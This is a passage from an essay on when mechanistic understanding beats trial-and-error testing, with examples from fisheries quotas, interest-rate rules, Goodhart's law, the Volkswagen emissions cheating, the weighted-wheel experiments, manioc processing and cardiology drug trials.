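Fisheries scientists call a rule tested in this way a *management procedure*. These rules are often very simple, and *Generic management procedures for data-poor fisheries* notes that the fishing industry finds them much easier to understand than complex assessments.

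This method combines white-box and black-box reasoning. Scientists use mechanistic models to test a rule that sets the yearly quota from survey data. They don't need to know which of their simulated fisheries is closest to the real one, as long as the rule works tolerably in all of them. And because the quota comes from the survey, it doesn't change every time somebody revises a model.

Geromont and Butterworth (2015), in *Complex assessments or simple management procedures for efficient fisheries management*, looked back at 20 years of managing four North Atlantic fish stocks. Official advice in that period came from complex assessments that used age data, and they compared the results with what simple rules based only on survey indices could have achieved. The simple rules would have given virtually the same catch and the same risk to the stock, with quotas that varied much less from year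 to year. This was true even for stocks whose assessments had repeatedly erred in the same direction, which scientists discovered only as later data came in.

Nobody fished these stocks under the simple rules, so the comparison depends on a model of how the fish would have responded. Southern bluefin tuna provides some evidence from real fishing. In 2011, when the spawning stock was at roughly 5% of its unfished size, the countries that fish for the tuna adopted a tested rule. By 2020, scientists estimated the stock at about 20%. But there was no comparison group, and the countries had cut their quotas before 2011.

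*Performance review of simple management procedures* (Carruthers, Kell and colleagues, 2016) found in simulations that simple procedures could outperform some data-rich assessments, and that the results were most sensitive to biased catch data. A biased index of fish abundance can also hide a decline. Suppose managers use the boats' catch per hour as the index, and the boats get 3% better at finding fish every year. If the stock falls by 3% a year, the index barely moves. After 20 years, 46% of the fish are gone and the rule has hardly changed the quota.

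A detailed model fitted to the same data can fail too. In the 1980s, assessments of cod off Newfoundland relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups that the trawlers could find. The assessments overestimated the stock, and Canada had to close the fishery in 1992.

### Setting interest rates

Central banks raise interest rates to slow inflation and lower them to support the economy. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule for this, with every figure in per cent:

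interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The *output gap* is how far the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, the interest rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the interest rate rises to 7%. Because the rate rises by more than inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for rising prices.

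A central bank could instead use a detailed model of the economy and calculate the policy that keeps inflation and output steadiest. Within that model, no simple rule can do better. In 2010 Taylor and John Williams reviewed research on what happens if the model is wrong. They concluded that the best policy in one model can do badly in others, whereas well-chosen simple rules do acceptably in many.

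Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and Williams had shown this in 1999 with four models of the US economy. They got good results from rules that adjust the interest rate from its current level in response to inflation and the output gap. The operator's rule uses the same idea when it adds a fraction of the error to the input. More complicated rules did hardly any better in the model they were designed for, and typically did worse in the other three. Their extra terms exploited details that differed between models, such as how quickly prices respond.

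In 2013 Athanasios Orphanides and Wieland ran a similar test with 11 models of the euro area. Policies designed for one model were again fragile. A simple rule that adjusted the interest rate in response to current inflation and growth was quite robust, and so were policies designed to do well on average across the models. As in fisheries, the evidence for the simple rules comes from mechanistic models, so a rule that works in all 11 could still fail if they all leave out something important.

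Taylor's rule also requires an estimate of the output gap, which nobody can observe directly. Orphanides has argued that in the 1970s US officials thought output was much further below its sustainable level than it really was. If officials believe the gap is −6% when it is zero, the rule sets the interest rate 3 percentage points too low. Rules that respond to growth avoid part of this problem, because statisticians can measure growth more reliably than the gap.

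### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when officials try to use it for control. He was writing about the money supply, and his point is close to the Lucas critique. People now use *Goodhart's law* more broadly, to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Setting a minimum leverage ratio can make the ratio less useful for identifying weak banks, even if no one lies. Suppose a bank has 100 in assets and 3 in capital, and has to reach 4%. It can raise another 1 in capital and use it to repay debt, which makes it safer. Or it can sell 25 of its assets to repay debt, which leaves 3 in capital against 75 in assets. If it sells its safest bonds, the remaining assets are riskier on average. A low ratio might have identified the bank as weak before the rule, but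 now its ratio is 4% whichever option it chose. This is probably part of the reason that the leverage ratio predicted failures poorly in the United States.

A measure is harder to game if people don't know when the regulator will take it. Haldane and Madouros mention that in 1869 the United States began asking banks for reports on surprise dates, so the banks couldn't tidy up their accounts beforehand.

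### The Volkswagen emissions test

Car makers, by contrast, knew exactly what the emissions test would involve. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. This was regulation by outcome, since a car passed if its exhaust was clean enough, however its engine worked.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

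In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken on board two Volkswagens and a BMW as they drove on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

A better black-box test had exposed the problem but not its cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It also recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. Regulators kept testing and threatened not to approve the next year's models, and in September 2015 the company admitted it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

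In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the code in the cars' engine computers. They found the exact conditions for switching between the two modes, including stored curves of distance against time that matched official test drives. A faulty part, or controls that worked badly on hills, could have caused high emissions on the road, but a faulty part wouldn't explain why the software contained a description of the test. Inspecting the code was also quicker than testing cars on the road. The researchers' program searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating device in more than 400.

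The program could search for these devices because the researchers already knew how they worked, and it might have missed one that worked differently. A road test can catch high emissions whatever causes them, unless the car recognises that test too. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory.

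## When is understanding worth its cost?

A mechanistic model takes time to build, and someone with only one problem to solve may spend more time building it than it saves. In another essay, Wentworth compares these models to capital investments, which cost a lot at the start and pay off through repeated use. Black-box search, such as trying things until something works, takes little effort to start but has to begin again with each new problem.

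One of his examples is a maze. Most people solve a maze by following a path until it hits a dead end, then going back and trying another. They could instead look for a long chain of walls with only one gap in it, since any route from one side of the chain to the other has to go through that gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it is worth the effort only for someone who must cross the same maze many times between different places.

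### The thirteenth problem

Suppose each problem takes 10 hours to solve by trial and error. A model of the system takes 100 hours to build and cuts the time per problem to 2 hours. Building the model saves time overall only if there are at least thirteen problems to solve, since it saves 96 hours over twelve problems and 104 over thirteen.

Only new problems count towards justifying a model, because a factory that finds a good machine setting by trial and error can keep using it until something changes. If its raw material changes every month, it has a new problem every month, and the model takes a little over a year to justify the work of building it. A start-up with enough money for six months, another of Wentworth's examples, can't wait that long.

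The model may also be wrong. Suppose trying a wrong model wastes 2 hours, and the problem then still takes 10 hours of trial and error. The table shows how many problems it takes, on average, for the time saved to make up for the time spent on the model.

| Chance that the model is right | If the user drops a wrong model after one failure | If the user tries the model first every time |
|---|---|---|
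| 100% | 13 | 13 |
| 80% | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 26 | 34 |
| 20% | 64 | Never |

Early checks reduce the risk. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, and the first 20 hours of work are enough to find out, the builder can stop there half the time. The average building time falls from 100 hours to 60, and the time saved makes up for it after 15 problems instead of 26. These figures hold only if the user notices when the model fails, since an unnoticed wrong answer could waste far more than 2 hours.

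Wentworth goes too far in describing the knowledge gained from mechanistic models as permanent. A model of a computer program may be of little use once somebody rewrites the program, and if that happens after eight problems, the model will have saved less time than the 100 hours spent on it. Knowledge of the laws of motion is much more likely to stay useful.

### Other investments

One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of debugging. A programmer can work out what the code is doing, or change lines more or less at random until the bug goes away. Most programmers this reader knew thought understanding the code was almost always better, but sometimes guessed when tired or stuck. The reader also thought that companies focused on short-term results push programmers to guess too often.

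Another reader argued that a stock of rough heuristics is an investment too. Someone who knows a few standard games from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, has a rough guide to many situations without a detailed model of any of them. In reply, Wentworth distinguished between learning a black-box method and using it. Learning to run a randomised test of two adverts is a lasting investment, but the result of any one test soon goes out of date. A good heuristic, however, can stay useful for years. If one takes an hour to learn and saves ten minutes per use, six uses make up for the time spent learning it.

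Wentworth also argues that black-box search can't find options outside the range somebody has set for it. A reader objected that genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary designs and keep the best, can be very creative. Wentworth agreed that a search can find surprising values for the variables it is given, but said that it can't find a variable nobody has noticed. For example, a company that refinances car loans can test a hundred adverts and keep the one that attracts the most customers. If it talks to customers, it may learn about a worry that none of the adverts mentions.

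### Starting a search from a known design

A third reader pointed out that nobody makes a calculator by trying random arrangements of transistors. Wentworth replied that engineers do use automatic search to improve a calculator's arithmetic circuits, but they start from a design they understand. A program can then look for changes that make the circuit smaller or faster without changing its answers. Suppose a circuit turns on a lamp if the door is open and it is dark, or if the door is open and it is light. The program can remove the light sensor, because the lamp comes on whenever the door is open. An engineer could spot this too, but couldn't find thousands of such savings in a large circuit.

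If a search has already found a good design, people can also study that design to learn why it works, which may take less effort than building a model from scratch.

### The weighted wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on whether people can improve a device without understanding it. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit at any of 12 distances from the centre, which made 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel is easier to spin when the weights are close to the centre, but it gets a better start when the top and downhill weights are further out, so the fastest wheels are a compromise.

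French university students worked in 14 chains of five, earning more money the faster they made a wheel travel. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Between the first student's last attempt and the fifth student's, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour. The highest possible speed was about 154.

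After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Their measured understanding did not improve along the chains, even though the wheels had improved a great deal. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 correct predictions, and the fifth students averaged 4.47. Random guessing would have scored about 3.3, since the students could also answer "no difference".

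In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel faster. Speed rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed, though the last students did slightly better than those in the other chains. But the theories affected which wheels students tried. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 read that the weights should be close to the centre, and they mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Another 17 read about moving the top and downhill weights outwards, and they mostly built lopsided wheels. Compared with students who had no theory, both groups did better on test questions about the factor they had read about and worse on questions about the other. Of the rest, 6 received a theory that covered both factors and 18 received one that covered neither.

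The narrower range of attempts may explain the gaps in understanding. Students who had received no theory, but happened to build only balanced wheels, also understood balance less well than the effect of keeping weights close to the centre. The wheel had only two factors, so the gain in understanding one made up for the loss on the other. In a device with twenty factors, a theory about one could lead people to neglect the rest. This part of the analysis was exploratory and some groups were small, so it is weaker evidence than the rise in speed.

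Wentworth points out that the students had little reason to try to understand how the wheel worked, because they had only one wheel and one track. On a different track, they might have had to start their search over, while someone who knew the physics could have reused the equations. He predicts that people would learn more if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels. Derex and colleagues didn't test this.

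Even partial understanding would have helped the search. Both good strategies keep the bottom and uphill weights close to the centre. Someone who knew only this could fix those two weights and search the other two, which would cut the number of arrangements from 20,736 to 144.

### Did the students understand the wheel?

The test of understanding offered "no difference" as an answer, but it was never correct. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the researchers who repeated the experiment in Lyon, students may have assumed that all three answers were equally common and so chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. The Lyon group, led by François Osiurak, removed this option, wrote longer tests, and found that understanding rose along with speed. If students did answer this way, the extra option would have hidden about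 a third of any improvement, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two experiments.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Wheel speed rose again. Scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to speed, but over the first four people in each chain, the quality of the written theories rose by about 0.4 points per person on a scale from 0 to 4. Better theories also went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels and the test involved comparing them. The theory scores may be misleading too, because participants read the previous person's theory before writing their own and may have copied parts of it. It is also unclear whether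 better theories led to faster wheels or the other way round.

The students in the original experiment weren't trying arrangements at random either. The psychologist Olivier Morin told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that the students had avoided changes that would slow the wheel, and that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. Derex and colleagues also noted that the students had useful intuitions about where to put the weights.

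A study of real tools reached a similar conclusion. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and compared their beliefs about bow design with engineering research. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, says that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding". But Harris told Seed Daily that some key aspects of the technology were more likely to involve causal knowledge. The evidence from wheels and bows therefore supports the claim that people can improve a technology with partial understanding, but doesn't show that they can do so with none.

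### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root whose bitter varieties can release enough cyanide to poison people. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* includes extracts from a book by Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution. Manioc processing is his main example of a tradition that holds more knowledge than its followers have. Women spend about a quarter of their day on the work. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a woman who wanted to save time might drop the other steps. Her family could then develop paralysis or a swollen thyroid years later, with no obvious link to the change. Henrich concludes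 that people who copied the whole procedure on faith did better than people who relied on their own reasoning.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, argue that the procedure needs less faith than this. The laborious early steps have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing acute poisoning, and the last step takes time but little effort. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relied on, told them that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans may have acquired this taste by growing up with the bread, and suggest testing the bread on people from other cultures.

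Both explanations are compatible with black-box reasoning, because a cook who waits for better bread doesn't need to know about cyanide. They differ on whether she notices a benefit within days or trusts her elders. The wheel experiment can't settle this, because its participants saw the result that mattered, the wheel's speed, within half a minute, whereas chronic cyanide poisoning takes years to appear. Högberg and colleagues also conclude that the wheel can't represent how bows, buildings or boats developed, partly because participants adjusted it through a computer and didn't depend on it for survival.

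*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying is also less reliable when circumstances change, since people who don't know why a technique works may not know how to adapt it. Poisoning has been a particular problem in parts of Africa where manioc was a new crop. But knowing how to process the roots doesn't always prevent poisoning. In 1981 the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling traced an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique to manioc. Everyone there knew the roots needed three days of processing. After a terrible harvest, farmers sold all their processed manioc at record prices, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields.

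Chemistry helps explain why the procedure works. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a food-safety report, says that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. The likely reason is that heat disables the enzymes that break down the poisonous compounds. Grating mixes the enzymes with these compounds, so grating the root first and heating it later gives the cyanide time to escape. Someone who knows this can predict that swapping the two steps would be dangerous.

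### What trial and selection needs

Trial and selection needs many attempts that each take little time and effort. If one change in a hundred is an improvement, five attempts have a 5% chance of finding one, while a hundred attempts have a 63% chance. With the wheel, a hundred attempts might take an afternoon. If it takes ten years to see whether a new way of preparing manioc is safe, one family would need a thousand years to make a hundred attempts. A hundred families could make them in ten years, but the others would have to recognise which family had done best and copy it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory research on culture, says that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for improvements to accumulate.

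The results also have to arrive promptly and reliably reflect what matters. A stopwatch measures the speed of a wheel directly. Bitterness is only a proxy for poison, though often a useful one, and *Bitter taste receptors* uses manioc as its main example of how taste protects people from toxic food. But manioc can lose its bitterness before it is safe to eat, so people who chose recipes by bitterness alone could settle on one that slowly poisons them.

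Finally, the failures have to be survivable. A student whose wheel didn't move could try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of killing the person who makes it, the chance of surviving a hundred attempts is 37%. When failure is that dangerous, a model may be worth building for a single problem. A chemist who knows that cyanide is the poison can measure how much a new recipe leaves behind before anyone eats it.

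## What has medicine learned by testing mechanisms against outcomes?

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats are a risk factor for death after a heart attack. Doctors thought an extra beat at the wrong moment could set off a fatal rhythm, so they expected that suppressing the beats would reduce sudden deaths. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, make heart cells harder to trigger by blocking the channels that let sodium in. Recordings of patients' hearts showed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

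The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the design, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to reach 4,400. Every patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats decreased went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo without they or their doctors knowing which. This selection favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose proxy measure hadn't improved.

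The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after patients had taken them for ten months on average.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial and was then tested alone in a second one. In the first two weeks of the second trial, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing.

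### How a correct mechanism can predict the wrong result

Extra beats may have been a sign of a badly damaged heart and not a cause of death. But the drugs could have killed people even if the doctors' theory was right. About 35 in every 1,000 patients died on placebo, and about 83 in every 1,000 died on the drugs. Suppose that suppressing extra beats would have prevented 10 of the 35 deaths, leaving 25. The drugs must then have killed 58 patients in some other way. The trial measured only the combined effect, so it can't show whether the theory about extra beats was true.

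The other route may have started from the same blocked sodium channels. Blocking them slows the electrical signal that spreads through the heart. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can circle back into tissue that has just recovered and start a dangerously fast rhythm. In 1991, the investigators considered the cause of the excess deaths unknown. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a recent review, attributes them to scars and a poor blood supply.

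This is a different problem from the supplement with ten uncertain steps. Every step in the reasoning about extra beats could have been right, and checking the steps more carefully wouldn't have revealed the danger. To find it, researchers had to either already know about the other route or count the deaths.

### Raising "good" cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. People with a lot of it in low-density particles (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with a lot in high-density particles (HDL) have fewer. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL. Several companies therefore developed drugs that block CETP, expecting the resulting rise in HDL cholesterol to protect the heart.

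Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%. In December 2006 the company stopped its main trial because 93 patients on the drug had died, compared with 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. So either higher HDL cholesterol protected the heart but torcetrapib's other effects outweighed the benefit, or higher HDL didn't protect the heart at all.

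Later CETP drugs helped to separate these explanations because they had little or no effect on blood pressure.

| Drug | Results | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 2006 | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | 2012 | 15,871 | +31% to +40% | Hardly changed | No significant difference |
| Evacetrapib | 2015 | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | No significant difference |
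| Anacetrapib | 2017 | 30,449 | +104% | −17% to −41%, depending on the test | 9% fewer |

Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, which is hard to explain if HDL cholesterol protects people. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found similar evidence in people with a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol without changing other blood fats. They expected carriers to have 13% fewer heart attacks, based on the usual link between HDL and heart disease, but carriers had about as many as people without it.

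Anacetrapib prevented some heart attacks, about as many as expected from its effect on LDL and similar particles. Merck still decided not to seek approval.

The newest drug in this class is obicetrapib, which its developers instead present as a way to lower LDL cholesterol. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports a cardiologist's case for using it in high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL targets. In the BROADWAY trial of 2,530 patients, it lowered LDL cholesterol by about a third compared with placebo. Patients on the drug also had 21% fewer major cardiovascular events over a year, but the uncertainty ranged from 46% fewer to 15% more.

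PREVAIL, a larger trial, should give a clearer answer. It began in March 2022 and enrolled over 9,500 patients, according to the drug's maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026). MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reported in August 2026 that the results were still blinded and that an independent board would review them in the first quarter of 2027. The company had also expanded the main outcome to include all procedures to reopen or bypass arteries, not only urgent ones. This provides more events to analyse, but a planned procedure depends partly on a doctor's judgement and matters less to a patient than a heart attack. By then a committee of the European Medicines Agency had recommended obicetrapib, before anyone knew whether it prevents heart attacks.

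Blocking CETP raised HDL cholesterol every time, as the chemists had expected, but it took more than ten years and about 70,000 patients to find out that the assumption about what HDL cholesterol does was wrong.

### How often do established treatments fail?

A *medical reversal* happens when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before. This happened with a balloon that doctors placed in the main artery of patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack. It inflated between beats to push blood into the heart muscle and deflated to make pumping easier. Guidelines recommended it, but in a 2012 trial of 600 patients, 39.7% of those with the balloon died within 30 days, against 41.3% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

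In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues published a search of more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading medical journals. They found 396 reversals. About a fifth of the reversals concerned heart and circulatory disease, more than any other category of disease, and a third involved drugs.

Many of the 3,000 trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed because nobody has adopted them yet, so the 13% figure isn't the share of medical practices that don't work. An earlier count by some of the same researchers is more useful here because it covered articles that tested an existing practice. Of those 363 articles, 40% reversed the practice, 38% supported it and the rest were inconclusive.

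Even 40% may be much too high for medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test the practices they doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers test the 100 they doubt most and find that 40 fail. The reversal rate is then 40%, although only 10% of all practices don't work. Leading journals may also prefer trials that overturn a practice.

A reversal also isn't necessarily a failure of mechanistic reasoning. Some reversed practices were based on a convincing mechanism, while others came from observing patients without a control group, which is black-box reasoning done badly. The count of reversals doesn't distinguish between the two. It also can't include mechanism-based treatments that nobody would compare with no treatment, such as stitching a severed artery.

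### Targets with genetic support

The best evidence for relying on mechanisms comes from drug development. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues published a study of more than 29,000 pairs of a drug's target in the body and a disease that a company hoped to treat by acting on that target. For about 7% of the pairs, human genetic data linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Drugs with this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from first human tests to the market. If one in ten drugs without genetic support reached the market, about one in four with it would.

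The advantage was larger when researchers could be confident which gene was responsible, and it appeared mainly in the later stages of testing, where drugs most often fail because they don't help patients. Genetic support may not explain all of the advantage, since companies chose which drugs to develop and how much effort to put into each. But a factor of 2.6 is large in a field where most attempts fail.

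Genetic evidence correctly suggested that blocking a protein called PCSK9 would help prevent cardiovascular disease, but it didn't accurately predict by how much. A 2006 study found that Black Americans born with a disabled copy of the PCSK9 gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without one. In 2017, a trial of evolocumab, a drug that blocks the protein, found 15% fewer major cardiovascular events. Carriers have low LDL cholesterol from birth, while the patients took the drug for about two years. The 88% figure was also imprecise because the study included fewer than 100 carriers.

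Genetic support is partly black-box evidence. Inheritance changes an input, the amount or strength of one protein, and researchers record who falls ill decades later. They learn which protein to target without having to trace the steps between it and the disease. In CAST, doctors had no comparable record of how people with fewer extra heartbeats throughout life fared.

A drug can fail to improve outcomes even when genetic evidence supports its mechanism. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, and people who inherit high levels of it have more heart disease. The first large trial of a drug targeting Lp(a) reported its results in November 2026. The drug, pelacarsen, lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reports that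 it did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke and urgent artery procedures among 8,323 patients. All of them already had cardiovascular disease, so the treatment may have come too late to undo decades of damage. The drug may also have another effect that cancels the benefit. Trials of other Lp(a) drugs, or of earlier treatment, could help decide between these explanations.

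### Which trials to run, and whom they apply to

Researchers can't test every substance on every disease, so they use mechanisms to choose which treatments to test. How well they choose also affects how far they can trust a positive result. Suppose that 1,000 treatments go to trial, that a trial detects 90% of the treatments that work, and that 2.5% of useless treatments look beneficial by chance. If researchers pick treatments blindly and 1% of them work, the trials produce 9 true successes and about 25 false ones, so a positive result is probably wrong. If knowledge of mechanisms raises the share that work to 20%, the trials produce 180 true successes and 20 false ones, and a positive result is probably right.

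Mechanisms also help researchers choose patients for trials. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab attaches to a protein called HER2, which about a fifth of breast tumours make in excess. If the drug helps only patients with these tumours, the average effect in a trial of all breast cancer patients will be about a fifth as large as in a trial of these patients alone. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so the trial of all patients would need about 25 times as many.

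After a trial, doctors have to decide which other patients its result applies to. CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Guidelines later discouraged flecainide for people with almost any structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that this advice went beyond the evidence. Few CAST patients had had their arteries reopened or bypassed. If the drugs killed by slowing signals through muscle that was scarred and short of blood, they may be safer in a heart with neither problem.

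This argument is reasonable, but the same type of argument led doctors to prescribe the drugs in the first place. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* adds some evidence from 236 people who took flecainide for rhythm problems that start above the ventricles. Their survival over six years was similar to that of 154 patients at a specialist clinic. But the groups were small and patients weren't assigned to them at random, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate increase in deaths. The mechanism is a good reason to run a new trial in these patients, but a weaker reason to treat them without one.

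### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

The evidence-based medicine movement, which emerged in the 1990s, ranks types of evidence by how much doctors should rely on them. A widely used 2011 ranking from Oxford puts mechanism-based reasoning at the bottom. The philosopher Jeremy Howick led the group that wrote it, but that same year he published a qualified defence of such reasoning.

Howick distinguishes a mechanism from *mechanistic reasoning*, the inference from a mechanism to the claim that a treatment will help patients. He sees two main weaknesses in this reasoning. People usually know only part of the relevant mechanisms, and the mechanisms may not behave the same way every time. But he accepts that mechanistic reasoning can support a treatment if the known mechanism has no important gaps and the reasoner accounts for its complexity and uncertainty.

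A gap is hard to recognise beforehand. Cardiologists in 1987 didn't think they were missing anything that would more than double the death rate. Howick's conditions are easiest to meet when the chain is short and the effect is large and fast, as when doctors first gave insulin to children who were dying because their bodies made none. But in such cases doctors can also see the result within days, so they hardly need to rely on the mechanism.

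In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing that one thing causes another in medicine normally requires two kinds of evidence, a view known as the *Russo-Williamson thesis*. One is evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a trial in which treated patients do better. The other is evidence of a mechanism that connects them.

A 2001 trial shows why somebody might want both outcome data and a plausible mechanism. Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, then had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Almost nobody concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because no known mechanism would allow it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the share of such treatments that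 work is so close to zero that nearly any positive result is false.

Critics of the thesis point to treatments that doctors rightly accepted before they knew the mechanism. People took aspirin for pain for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Defenders reply that the thesis requires only evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. That makes the thesis easier to defend but much weaker, because a large, well-run trial is itself evidence that some mechanism exists. The trial might then satisfy both requirements, and the thesis would no longer require researchers to look inside the body.

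In April 1847, 18% of mothers died in Ignaz Semmelweis's maternity clinic in Vienna. He then made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses, and by that summer the death rate had fallen to around 1% to 2%. Many leading doctors rejected his explanation, which Russo and Williamson attribute partly to the lack of a plausible mechanism before germ theory. Requiring a plausible mechanism may describe how doctors form beliefs, but following it as a rule would have led to more deaths. Washing hands was cheap and safe, so the drop in deaths was reason enough to do it, whether or not anyone had established the cause.

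The thesis is most convincing as an account of when to consider a causal question settled. Doctors often have to act before that point, and how much evidence they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### When there are too few patients for a trial

Some genetic diseases are too rare for a large trial. Doctors treated a child known as Baby KJ, who had the rare disorder CPS1 deficiency, with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. In November 2025 Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then senior officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used his case to propose a "plausible mechanism" route to approval, according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*.

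The agency published draft terms in February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that they don't create a new legal standard. A developer still needs one adequate, well-controlled study with confirming evidence, but the study can be very small and can compare patients with records of untreated people. The developer has to meet five conditions:

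- identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease;
- design a therapy that acts on that abnormality or on a closely connected process;
- have good records of how the disease develops without treatment;
- confirm that the therapy reached and changed its target;
- show that patients improve.

Patients still have to improve, and the mechanism helps to show that the therapy, not luck, caused the improvement. According to the FDA's press release, a biomarker (a biological measurement such as a protein level) can stand in for better health under ordinary approval only if it is established to predict a benefit to patients. Before 1989 many cardiologists would have said that suppressing extra heartbeats met this condition.

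Records of untreated patients are most useful when the disease is predictable and the therapy has a dramatic effect. Suppose four of five treated children improve. If only 5% of untreated children improve, the chance of seeing at least four improve by luck is about 3 in 100,000. If half of untreated children improve, the chance is 19%. This is why the condition about records matters and why patient groups object to it. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports their worry about therapies that only slow a disease. Very rare diseases may also have few records to compare with.

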